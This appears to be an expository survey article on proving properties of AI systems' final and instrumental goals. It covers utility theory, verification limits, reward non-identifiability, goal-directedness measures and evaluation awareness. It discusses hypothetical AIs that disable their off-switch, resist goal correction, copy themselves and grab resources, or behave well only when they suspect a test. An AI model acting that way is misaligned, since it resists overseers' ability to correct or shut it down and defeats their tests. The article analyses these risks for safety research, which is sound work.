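# Provable guarantees about the final and instrumental goals of AI systems

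## What it means to prove something about a machine's goals

A guarantee about an AI system is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, the system has a certain property, either always or with at least a given probability. Engineers routinely prove such statements about chip designs. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have hoped to prove them about what an AI system is trying to achieve and what it will do to achieve it. They doubt that testing alone can settle those questions for a system that can act in ways its makers never foresaw. Most of the theorems so far are about mathematical models of agents, and much of the difficulty is in extending the results to a running machine.

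### Agents and their goals

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a standard description. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the world's state, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that gives its next action for each history of observations and actions. Its world model is its account of how states produce observations and how actions change states, which may be wrong. A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events. An ideal agent adopts the policy with the highest expected utility, computed with its own world model.

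John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classical reason for describing goals by a single number. Suppose an agent choosing between lotteries over outcomes can compare any two lotteries, never prefers them in a circle, does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities change slightly, and keeps its preference between two lotteries when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Then there is a utility function, unique apart from its scale and zero point, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent behaves as if it maximizes this function but need not store it anywhere, and a real system may violate these conditions.

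In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) illustrates the danger of instrumental goals with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose its utility is 1 if a cup of coffee is on its owner's desk by nine o'clock and 0 otherwise. Delivering the coffee is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Reaching the kitchen is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because doing so helps it deliver the coffee (later work defines this relationship precisely with causal diagrams). Now suppose the robot has an off-switch, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will press it before nine. If nobody does, the coffee always arrives on time, so leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling the switch first takes a little time but raises the chance of the coffee arriving on time to 0.98, because the robot can't deliver it once switched off. A robot that maximises expected utility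 will therefore disable the switch, even though its utility function doesn't mention switches or survival.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. In a lecture on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged, copies itself to other machines and steals resources, all to play more chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and keeping one's present final goals, serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely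 to pursue them.

Bostrom argues for both theses but does not formally prove either. If they are right, they show why a proof would be useful. Intelligence alone does not guarantee a good final goal, so someone has to establish that the goal is good. And even an innocuous final goal, like getting coffee, leaves open how the system will pursue it.

Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing a utility function into them. Training often uses a reward function, which gives the system's actions a numerical score. Levine notes that the trained system often does not pursue that score, especially when conditions differ from those in training. Its learned goal, if it has one, may be different, so a theorem about the reward function does not automatically apply to that goal.

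### Testing many cases and proving all of them

Suppose the robot's makers try it in three thousand kitchens and it never touches its switch. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they may conclude that it fails in fewer than about one kitchen in a thousand, provided later kitchens resemble those in the trial. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this condition can fail with the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record stops being good evidence of safety if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The paper also notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways past its safety precautions within a day of its release. Worse, a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

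A proof covers cases that nobody has tried. Checking a million pairs of even numbers suggests that two even numbers always have an even sum. Writing them as 2a and 2b, with sum 2(a + b), proves it for every pair. To prove something about the robot, its makers need a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of the property they want. They usually also need a world model of their own, because whether "the switch still works" depends on the kitchen as well as the robot's output. Finally, they need a verifier, a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that fails. A sound verifier may still reject systems that meet the specification, and some of these rejections are unavoidable because many questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer them correctly for every input.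 In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that results of this sort rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for the proof language MetaMath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrustworthy AI could therefore search for the proof, and its owner would only have to trust the checker. In September 2026, Levine described AI systems as taking part in mathematical discovery and often delivering proofs that a machine can check. This makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't ensure that the proved statement is the one anybody needed.

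### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees about AI systems share a form: *under assumptions A, system S has property P with probability at least 1 − ε*. When ε is zero, the property holds in every case that A allows. For the coffee robot, S could be its policy, and A could be a floor plan of the kitchen plus a description of how the motors respond to commands. P could be that the robot never damages its off-switch, and ε could be one in a million per day. Even if the proof is flawless, the owner can still end up with a robot that nobody can switch off.

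A proof's assumptions can leave out features of the real system that matter. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search algorithm to make an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, and a theorem about such a board would not have covered it. Likewise, the coffee robot's floor plan may omit the extension lead that powers the switch.

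Small errors in a world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a robot acts once a second and ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 70 per cent after an hour and about 6 per cent after eight hours. The robot may be far more likely to stay safe than that, but the proof no longer gives much reason to think so.

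A theorem about an AI system may not describe the system that is actually running. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from computer hardware. A circuit diagram may permit a proof that no program can alter a certain memory cell without writing to it. But in a "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters the protected cell anyway. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes ideal transistors. A software update creates the same problem, because the theorem was proved for the old policy.

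Then there is the property. A robot that locks the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch has not damaged it, and so meets the specification. Cryptographers learned this early. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing has a much easier time. Rabin's proof stood, but his definition of security had left that attack out. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) tells the story as a warning to AI researchers. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that studies how to make advanced AI safe.)

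A small ε often depends on an unstated assumption, such as that failures are independent. Suppose the robot has two cameras, each of which misses a hand reaching for the switch once in a thousand times. Both miss it once in a million times if they fail independently, but closer to once in a thousand if steam from the kettle fogs them together.

The proof can also be wrong. MIRI cites a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof was found to contain an error. Machine checking makes such errors much less likely but doesn't address the other weaknesses.

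### Four different claims

People who speak of proving that an AI is safe may have any of four claims in mind.

1. **Content.** The system's final goal is the right one.
2. **Persistence.** The final goal stays the same while the system learns, rewrites itself or builds successors, meaning later systems that it creates or turns itself into.
3. **Means.** The system will not pursue certain instrumental goals, such as disabling its off-switch.
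4. **Effects.** What happens in the world stays within stated bounds, whatever the system's goals are.

None of the first three implies another. Three coffee robots, each with exactly one of the properties, are enough to show it.

The first robot has exactly the goals its owner would want it to have, including caring for guests with allergies. To save memory, it deletes the part about guests because it expects none. Omohundro and Bostrom both list saving storage among the reasons an agent might not preserve its goals. The robot also mistakes its owner's hand for a toddler's and, acting on a good goal, blocks the switch.

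The second robot's goal is to fill as many cups as possible, and its makers have proved that this goal survives every update. The robot disables its switch because it can't fill cups while it is off. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes this kind of success as one way to wipe out the human species. A designer learns how to keep a goal fixed through self-improvement but doesn't understand how to choose a goal that does what the designer thinks it does.

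The third robot has a layer of code that updates can't change, which stops it from interfering with the switch or with anyone trying to reach it. Its goal is again to fill as many cups as possible, though tomorrow's update may change that to filling teapots. The owner can turn the robot off if they are home when the coffee overflows.

A final goal with truly right content might already include respect for the off-switch, but as the first robot shows, the argument also needs the robot's beliefs to be accurate and its planning sound. Those are large additions to A. Persistence can even conflict with the claim about means. Bostrom points out that an agent will better achieve its present goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them, including its owner's corrections. Research plans tend to keep the problems apart for this reason. Soares and Fallenstein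 ask separately how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make an agent that helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski adds that it is not enough for a system to have a safe property at the start if it later has a motive to remove its safeguards.

The claim about effects differs somewhat from the others because proving it doesn't require knowing the robot's goals. If the coffee machine's valve cannot release more than one cup an hour, the kitchen stays dry whatever those goals are. But the proof depends heavily on the description of the valve, the pipes and everything else the robot could use to cause a flood.

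### A short history of the hope

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, was mainly concerned with whether an AI's goal would persist as the AI improved itself. Such an AI may rewrite its code thousands of times. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives ten thousand rewrites is below one in twenty thousand. In a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI reproduces, he explained why proof seemed to avoid this problem. If the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. The Singularity Institute accordingly described its aim as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement", and called this Friendly AI.

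In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to model agents that approve successors with similar goals, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, posed an obstacle. That year, MIRI publicly rejected the phrase "provably friendly" if it meant certainty. Its staff expected proofs to raise confidence in a design, and thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world.

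Russell (2017) shifted the emphasis to the content of a machine's goals, calling on the field to reorient itself towards "provably beneficial systems". He wanted a theorem showing that people are provably better off with the robot if it solves a certain formal problem. In his candidate for that problem, the machine has no fixed objective, such as fetching coffee. In Russell's later version, the robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. The best policies in this "assistance game" include asking permission and allowing people to switch the robot off. If that is right, a claim about the means a machine will use follows from a claim about the content of its goal, together with its uncertainty about human preferences.

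The proposals of 2023 and 2024 turned to proving claims about an AI system's effects. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification while AI writes both the code and the proof that the code meets it, and they want hardware that runs only code with such a proof. They call this the only path to controllable advanced AI. Both then joined Russell, Dalrymple, Skalse and twelve others in proposing "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier checks an AI system or its output against a specification and a world model. The guarantee is meant to hold however developers produced the AI, even if nobody can interpret how it works.

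Yudkowsky no longer asks for a proof. According to the book's website, a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people who write it may be wrong about how the real world works. Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that using a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so others can inspect them. Both sides accept that a theorem about the real world is only as good as its assumptions. They disagree about whether people can write down good enough assumptions for a machine that may understand the world better than people do.

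## Final goals: how they are defined and whether behaviour reveals them

Proving that an AI system has the right final goal requires first establishing what its final goal is. This was easy for the coffee robot because its makers had written the goal down. Nobody writes down the goal of a trained system, and researchers disagree about what kind of thing to look for. Most of the relevant mathematics is about inferring the goal from the system's behaviour.

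### Three definitions

When designers program a system by hand, its final goal can be defined as the utility function they gave it, and a proof about the goal can start from that code. But the system's behaviour can suggest a different goal. Suppose a chess program assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a loss but cannot search to the end of the game, so it chooses the move that leaves it with the most valuable pieces six moves later. Its written goal is to win, but a spectator who sees it take a bishop and allow checkmate might think its goal is to capture pieces.

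The spectator defines a system's final goal behaviourally, as the utility function that best describes what the system does. The usual defence comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. A goal in this sense need not be stored anywhere in the system, so the definition applies to trained networks, animals and companies.

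Other researchers define the final goal as a representation, inside the network, of a state of affairs, which steers the system's choices towards that state. This definition allows for a system that behaves well only because good behaviour currently serves some other end, the case that worries safety researchers most. The definition is also the hardest to apply, because researchers need a theory of which internal quantities count as goals.

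Levine describes a model from theoretical neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution *g* over observations, rather than a utility function. The distribution represents what the agent would like to observe. For example, an animal whose *g* is concentrated on temperature readings near 37°C will be surprised to feel itself cooling and will look for somewhere warm. Adding up log *g* over a series of observations gives a utility function, so each kind of goal can be translated into the other, apart from an extra term that rewards gathering information. The difficulties below therefore affect both.

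### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

The behavioural definition gets its mathematical respectability from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Write L ≽ M when an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L(ω) for the probability that L gives to outcome ω. If the agent's preferences meet the four conditions described earlier, there is a utility function *u* such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)·u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)·u(ω).

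The theorem also suggests how to measure *u*. Its scale and zero point are arbitrary, so we can assign a value of 0 to no coffee and 1 to hot coffee. If the robot is indifferent between lukewarm coffee for certain and a 70 per cent chance of hot coffee (with no coffee otherwise), lukewarm coffee has a value of 0.7.

There is some reason to expect capable systems to meet the conditions. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may weed such agents out. But Levine points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since an agent that maximised expected utility would have to compare an exponentially large number of possible futures.

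The theorem starts from preferences between all possible lotteries, but an observer sees only the choices that a system made in the situations it happened to meet. The theorem also does not specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories that include the system's own actions, every system maximises some function, such as one that assigns 1 to each history in which the system does exactly what it would have done anyway and 0 to the rest. Even a stone lying still would count as a maximiser. A useful behavioural definition of goals has to exclude such functions.

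### Measuring goal-directedness

One way to exclude them is to ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, and to allow only goals about things other than the behaviour itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is before moving left or right.

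The calculation starts from a hypothesis, here that the mouse gets utility +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every level of success the mouse could achieve, the next step finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This gives a family of predictions, running from a mouse that always gets the cheese, through one that wanders at random, to one that always avoids it. The last step picks the member of the family that best predicts the real mouse and compares its accuracy with that of a coin toss:

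MEG = (average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best prediction) − (average log-probability under random choice).

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum MEG of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change MEG, and that MEG is zero for a purely random policy and for any goal the system cannot influence.

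A high score does not identify a final goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure tracks how predictable the mouse is, regardless of whether it seeks or avoids the cheese. According to the paper, attaching a minus sign to below-chance performance would fix this. A deeper problem appeared in experiments with a small grid containing a cliff and a goal region of one to four squares. Each experiment computed the optimal policy for a region and then searched for the utility function that best explained that policy. When the region was large, the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares explained it better than the full region for which it had been computed.

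They also proved that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. For example, if the coffee robot can affect whether coffee is delivered only through whether it reaches the kitchen, it will score at least as high for reaching the kitchen as for delivering coffee. In such cases, the scores don't show whether the intermediate outcome is a final goal or only an instrumental one.

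A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables the investigator thinks to measure. Any deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions, so scoring a chatbot against the text it writes would reveal little. The investigator would also miss a strong goal about a variable that nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

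### Tests on a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared each move with the best available one, in mazes that were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open to densely walled. The model did worse in larger and denser mazes. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

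The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

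It is unclear what goal, if any, led the model to the key. The model may have a weak final goal of collecting keys. It may have expected the key to be useful, in which case the goal was instrumental and the belief was wrong. Or it may have learned to pick up keys from millions of texts about games, without pursuing any goal. The failures in large mazes are also ambiguous because, as Arghal and colleagues acknowledge, a system that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the ability.

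### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this ambiguity for over two decades. They start with a policy and look for a reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000, noted that a reward of zero everywhere fits any observed behaviour, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. To choose among the reward functions that fit, they preferred the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but that preference comes from the algorithm and not from the data.

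*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly which reward functions remain possible after unlimited observation. The paper models an agent that moves between finitely many states, gets a reward R(s, a, s′) when action *a* takes it from state *s* to state *s′*, and discounts rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.

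Some of the ambiguity comes from "potential shaping". Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The coffee robot then receives a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces the penalty to 9, which cancels the bonus. If it stays longer, it also receives a penalty of 1 per step, and the discounted penalties still cancel the bonus. Over the robot's lifetime, these bonuses and penalties change the total reward only by an amount fixed by the starting state. A reward function for coffee alone therefore has the same optimal policies as one that also rewards entering the kitchen, in every environment with these states and this discount.

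An optimal agent's behaviour reveals even less about its reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that its policy reveals which actions are best in each state but almost nothing about how much worse the others are. A robot that never knocks over a vase may assign a broken vase a far lower reward than an intact one, or only a slightly lower one. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If a known formula relates how often it chooses an action to how much worse that action is than the best one, the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward the agent loses by it. The only remaining ambiguity is then potential shaping and one other transformation, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

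That second transformation can be dangerous in a new environment. Suppose the robot fills the cup nine times in ten when it pours, and spills on the floor otherwise. One reward function gives 1 for a full cup and 0 for a spill, an average of 0.9. Another gives 0 for a full cup and 9 for a spill, which also averages 0.9. The robot can instead ask its owner to pour, which is worth 0.6 under both functions, so in this kitchen it pours under either one. In a kitchen with a wobbly table, where it spills half the time, pouring is worth 0.5 under the first function, so the robot asks its owner. Under the second, pouring is worth 4.5, so the robot still pours.

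Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Wherever the probabilities of an action's results differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average value in the new one. The result depends on letting rewards vary with what happens after the action. The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good policy for the old environment, since every reward function that fits the old data recommends the same actions there. Asking about von Neumann-Morgenstern lotteries doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because even complete preferences between lotteries over whole histories leave room for a form of potential shaping and for any reward on transitions that never occur.

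### One policy and three accounts of it

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, whether perfectly or with mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about people, but their mathematics doesn't require the agent to be human. They split an agent into a reward function R and a "planner" *p*, which is whatever process turns R into a policy, however well or badly. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and *p* from it.

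Behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's final goals. For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, namely the rule "do π, whatever the reward". For example, if someone could pour coffee or tea and always pours coffee, at least three accounts of their goals and planning fit that behaviour.

| Account | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How the agent chooses |
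|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Fixed rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | Pours coffee regardless |

The same construction works for a policy of any complexity. In each state, the action the policy takes gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The policy will then be followed by an agent that maximises immediate reward, an agent that minimises the negative of that reward, and a lookup table of the policy's actions. Watching the agent in more environments cannot distinguish these three accounts, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment.

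A defender of the behavioural definition can fairly say that maximising R and minimising −R are the same for an agent that never makes mistakes, but not for one that might. If the person pours tea one morning in ten, it is unclear whether they slipped or sometimes want tea, and a helper who thinks it was a slip will take the teapot away. It is similarly unclear whether the language model that went out of its way for a useless key made a mistake or had getting the key as a goal.

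A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to large regret, where the regret of a policy is the gap between what it achieves under the true reward function and the most that any policy could achieve. For any policy a helper might follow, the regrets under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst results possible under R, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. For the R with the largest difference, that difference is also the worst possible regret, so an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can never rule out a regret of half the worst possible.

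Choosing the simplest account of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose the sensible account of an agent takes a million bits. A short additional program can apply its planner to its reward function to produce the policy, and then wrap the policy in the rule "do this, whatever the reward". The goalless account therefore takes at most a million bits plus a small constant. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so the account with exactly the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one.

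The shortest program may well contain the true goal as a working part. Simplicity helps an observer find a compact way to predict the agent, but it doesn't help them decide which part to label "goal" and which "planner".

The paper further argues that the sensible account is usually more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which actions count as mistakes. For instance, people's bids for goods shift just after they see an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human biases would need thousands of such details, and judgements about them vary between cultures and even within one person. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by examples. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. But a preference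 for simplicity fails to single out the sensible account even if the goalless and reversed accounts are only about as simple, and that weaker result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Knowing an AI's goal would not be enough to predict its behaviour either, because what it does also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can predict about an AI's behaviour outside its training environment, under unusually favourable assumptions. The observer knows the AI's utility function, the AI maximises that function according to its own world model, and the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

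Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which they code as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so the AI picks treatment 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that sets everybody's blood pressure to 1. Types 2, 3 and 5 have never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond. In one world model that fits all the data, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent. In another that fits equally well, treatment 1 cures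 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent. Two AIs with these different models behave identically on the original patients, but on the new ones the first stays with treatment 1 and the second switches to treatment 0.

The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Among the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, all recover on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0, which adds 0.4 to the recovery rate for treatment 1 and 0.2 to the rate for treatment 0. If the other 60 per cent would all recover only on treatment 0, the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If they would all recover only on treatment 1, it is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The observer can guarantee that the AI will avoid a treatment only if the whole range lies on one side of zero, so no guarantee is possible here.

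Training in several environments narrows such ranges, sometimes enough to exclude a dangerous decision. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour excludes any decision if the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how. They also show that behaviour can never establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair to an individual, if fairness means that the result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

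Relaxing the assumption about the goal weakens the lower limits on each treatment's advantage over the other. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that when the official measure indicates a recovery, the AI's notion agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The limit then falls from −0.4 to −0.64 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.82 for treatment 0. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the official measure, both limits fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the records give no information about what the AI will do next.

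### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Some recent theorems appear to suggest the opposite, because they do recover something definite from behaviour. Levine illustrates one, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, with a thermostat that makes a cold room colder after somebody rewires it to control a cooling unit. A system that kept succeeding after every such change, when told what had changed, would need to track what causes what. Richens and Everitt prove that the choices of such a system determine a causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The model is exact if the system always chooses optimally, and when its regret is small, the error grows in proportion to the regret. Their proof covers decisions that do not alter the variables on which the utility depends.

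Experimenters look for the point at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment B cures 60 per cent of patients, and treatment A can work only in patients with a certain trait. Experimenters vary the proportion of patients with the trait and tell the agent the proportion each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the proportion passes 75 per cent, it must rate the two treatments equally at that point. So 0.75 × x = 0.6, where x is A's cure rate in patients with the trait, and the agent must be acting as if x is 80 per cent.

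That calculation assumes the agent values all cures equally. Suppose instead that it dislikes A's side effects and values a cure by A at 0.8 of a cure by B. It would switch at the same point if it believed that A always works in patients with the trait. The switch reveals the product of a belief and a value, so an experimenter needs to know one to find the other.

Richens and Everitt, with David Abel, extended the approach to longer tasks in *General agents contain world models* (2025). For example, the coffee robot could be told to press the kettle's switch 100 times and to choose between two goals: having the switch work at most *k* times, or having it work more than *k* times. If the robot changes its choice when *k* reaches about 70, it is acting as though each press works 70 per cent of the time. With *n* presses, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents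 that usually fail.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that it is enough for the agent to do well on average over such bets, and that it may choose partly at random. He also shows that agents with only a partial view of the world must remember the distinctions that the bets test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 theorem to partial views and chance. But an agent need not track distinctions that no goal tests, and with a single press instead of a hundred it may not need an accurate model at all.

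The 2025 paper relates these results to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and tries to infer the goal. The new theorems take a policy and a goal and produce the world model. They also assume that the agent competently pursues whatever goal the experimenter sets, which is very nearly the point in dispute in a safety case. If an agent follows instructions in the experiment as a means to some other final goal, the experimenter can recover its world model but not that final goal.

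### Whether assumptions or internals settle the matter

People work out what others want all the time, and usually agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, such as which reward functions are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones, plus enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. This seems plausible for human preferences, since the observer and the observed have similar minds, but there is much less reason to trust the same assumptions about a neural network.

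More technical assumptions can also help identify goals from behaviour. If an agent is perfectly rational and generalises perfectly, and experimenters can design its surroundings at will, experiments can in principle identify its goal. However, if rewards depend on both the starting state and the resulting state, experiments still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Random mistakes of a known kind also provide information about an agent's goal, but treating systematic biases as random mistakes leads to wrong conclusions. A guarantee should list every such assumption it relies on. Behaviour cannot confirm the most important assumption, about how the system turns its goals into actions, because the same behaviour is equally compatible with the alternatives.

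Looking inside the system is more promising, because a lookup table and a search for the highest reward are different computations even when they give the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies only to observers who see only behaviour. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activity inside the language model as it solved mazes. The probes could decode a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. After the model had reasoned in text, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

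This is evidence about beliefs and plans, and it helps to distinguish a model that does not know where the goal is from one that isn't heading there, but it doesn't yet identify a final goal. The researchers had told the model where to go, and a network would have to represent that square whether it wanted to reach it for its own sake, to please the user or to pass a test. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to show which internal quantity the system pursues when the motives conflict, and they cannot yet prove this for large networks with interpretability methods.

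### When the system suspects a test

The theorems about behaviour assume that the agent follows one policy and that the observer sees a fair sample of it. Tests of current AI systems violate the second assumption if the system can tell that it is in a test. Watching a system while people use it would give a fairer sample, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release.)

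The AI company Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the audit linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about what those choices were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the awareness made the model behave better, worse or about the same.

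Suppose a model with a bad goal misbehaves in one task in a hundred when it thinks the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence against the bad goal. If it suspects a test 95 per cent of the time, its chance is about three in five, and a clean record is hardly evidence. If it always suspects a test, the number of tests makes no difference. As in the medical example, the testers have data for one value of a variable and want a conclusion about the other. Here the variable is the model's belief about whether it is being tested, which the testers can't reliably set.

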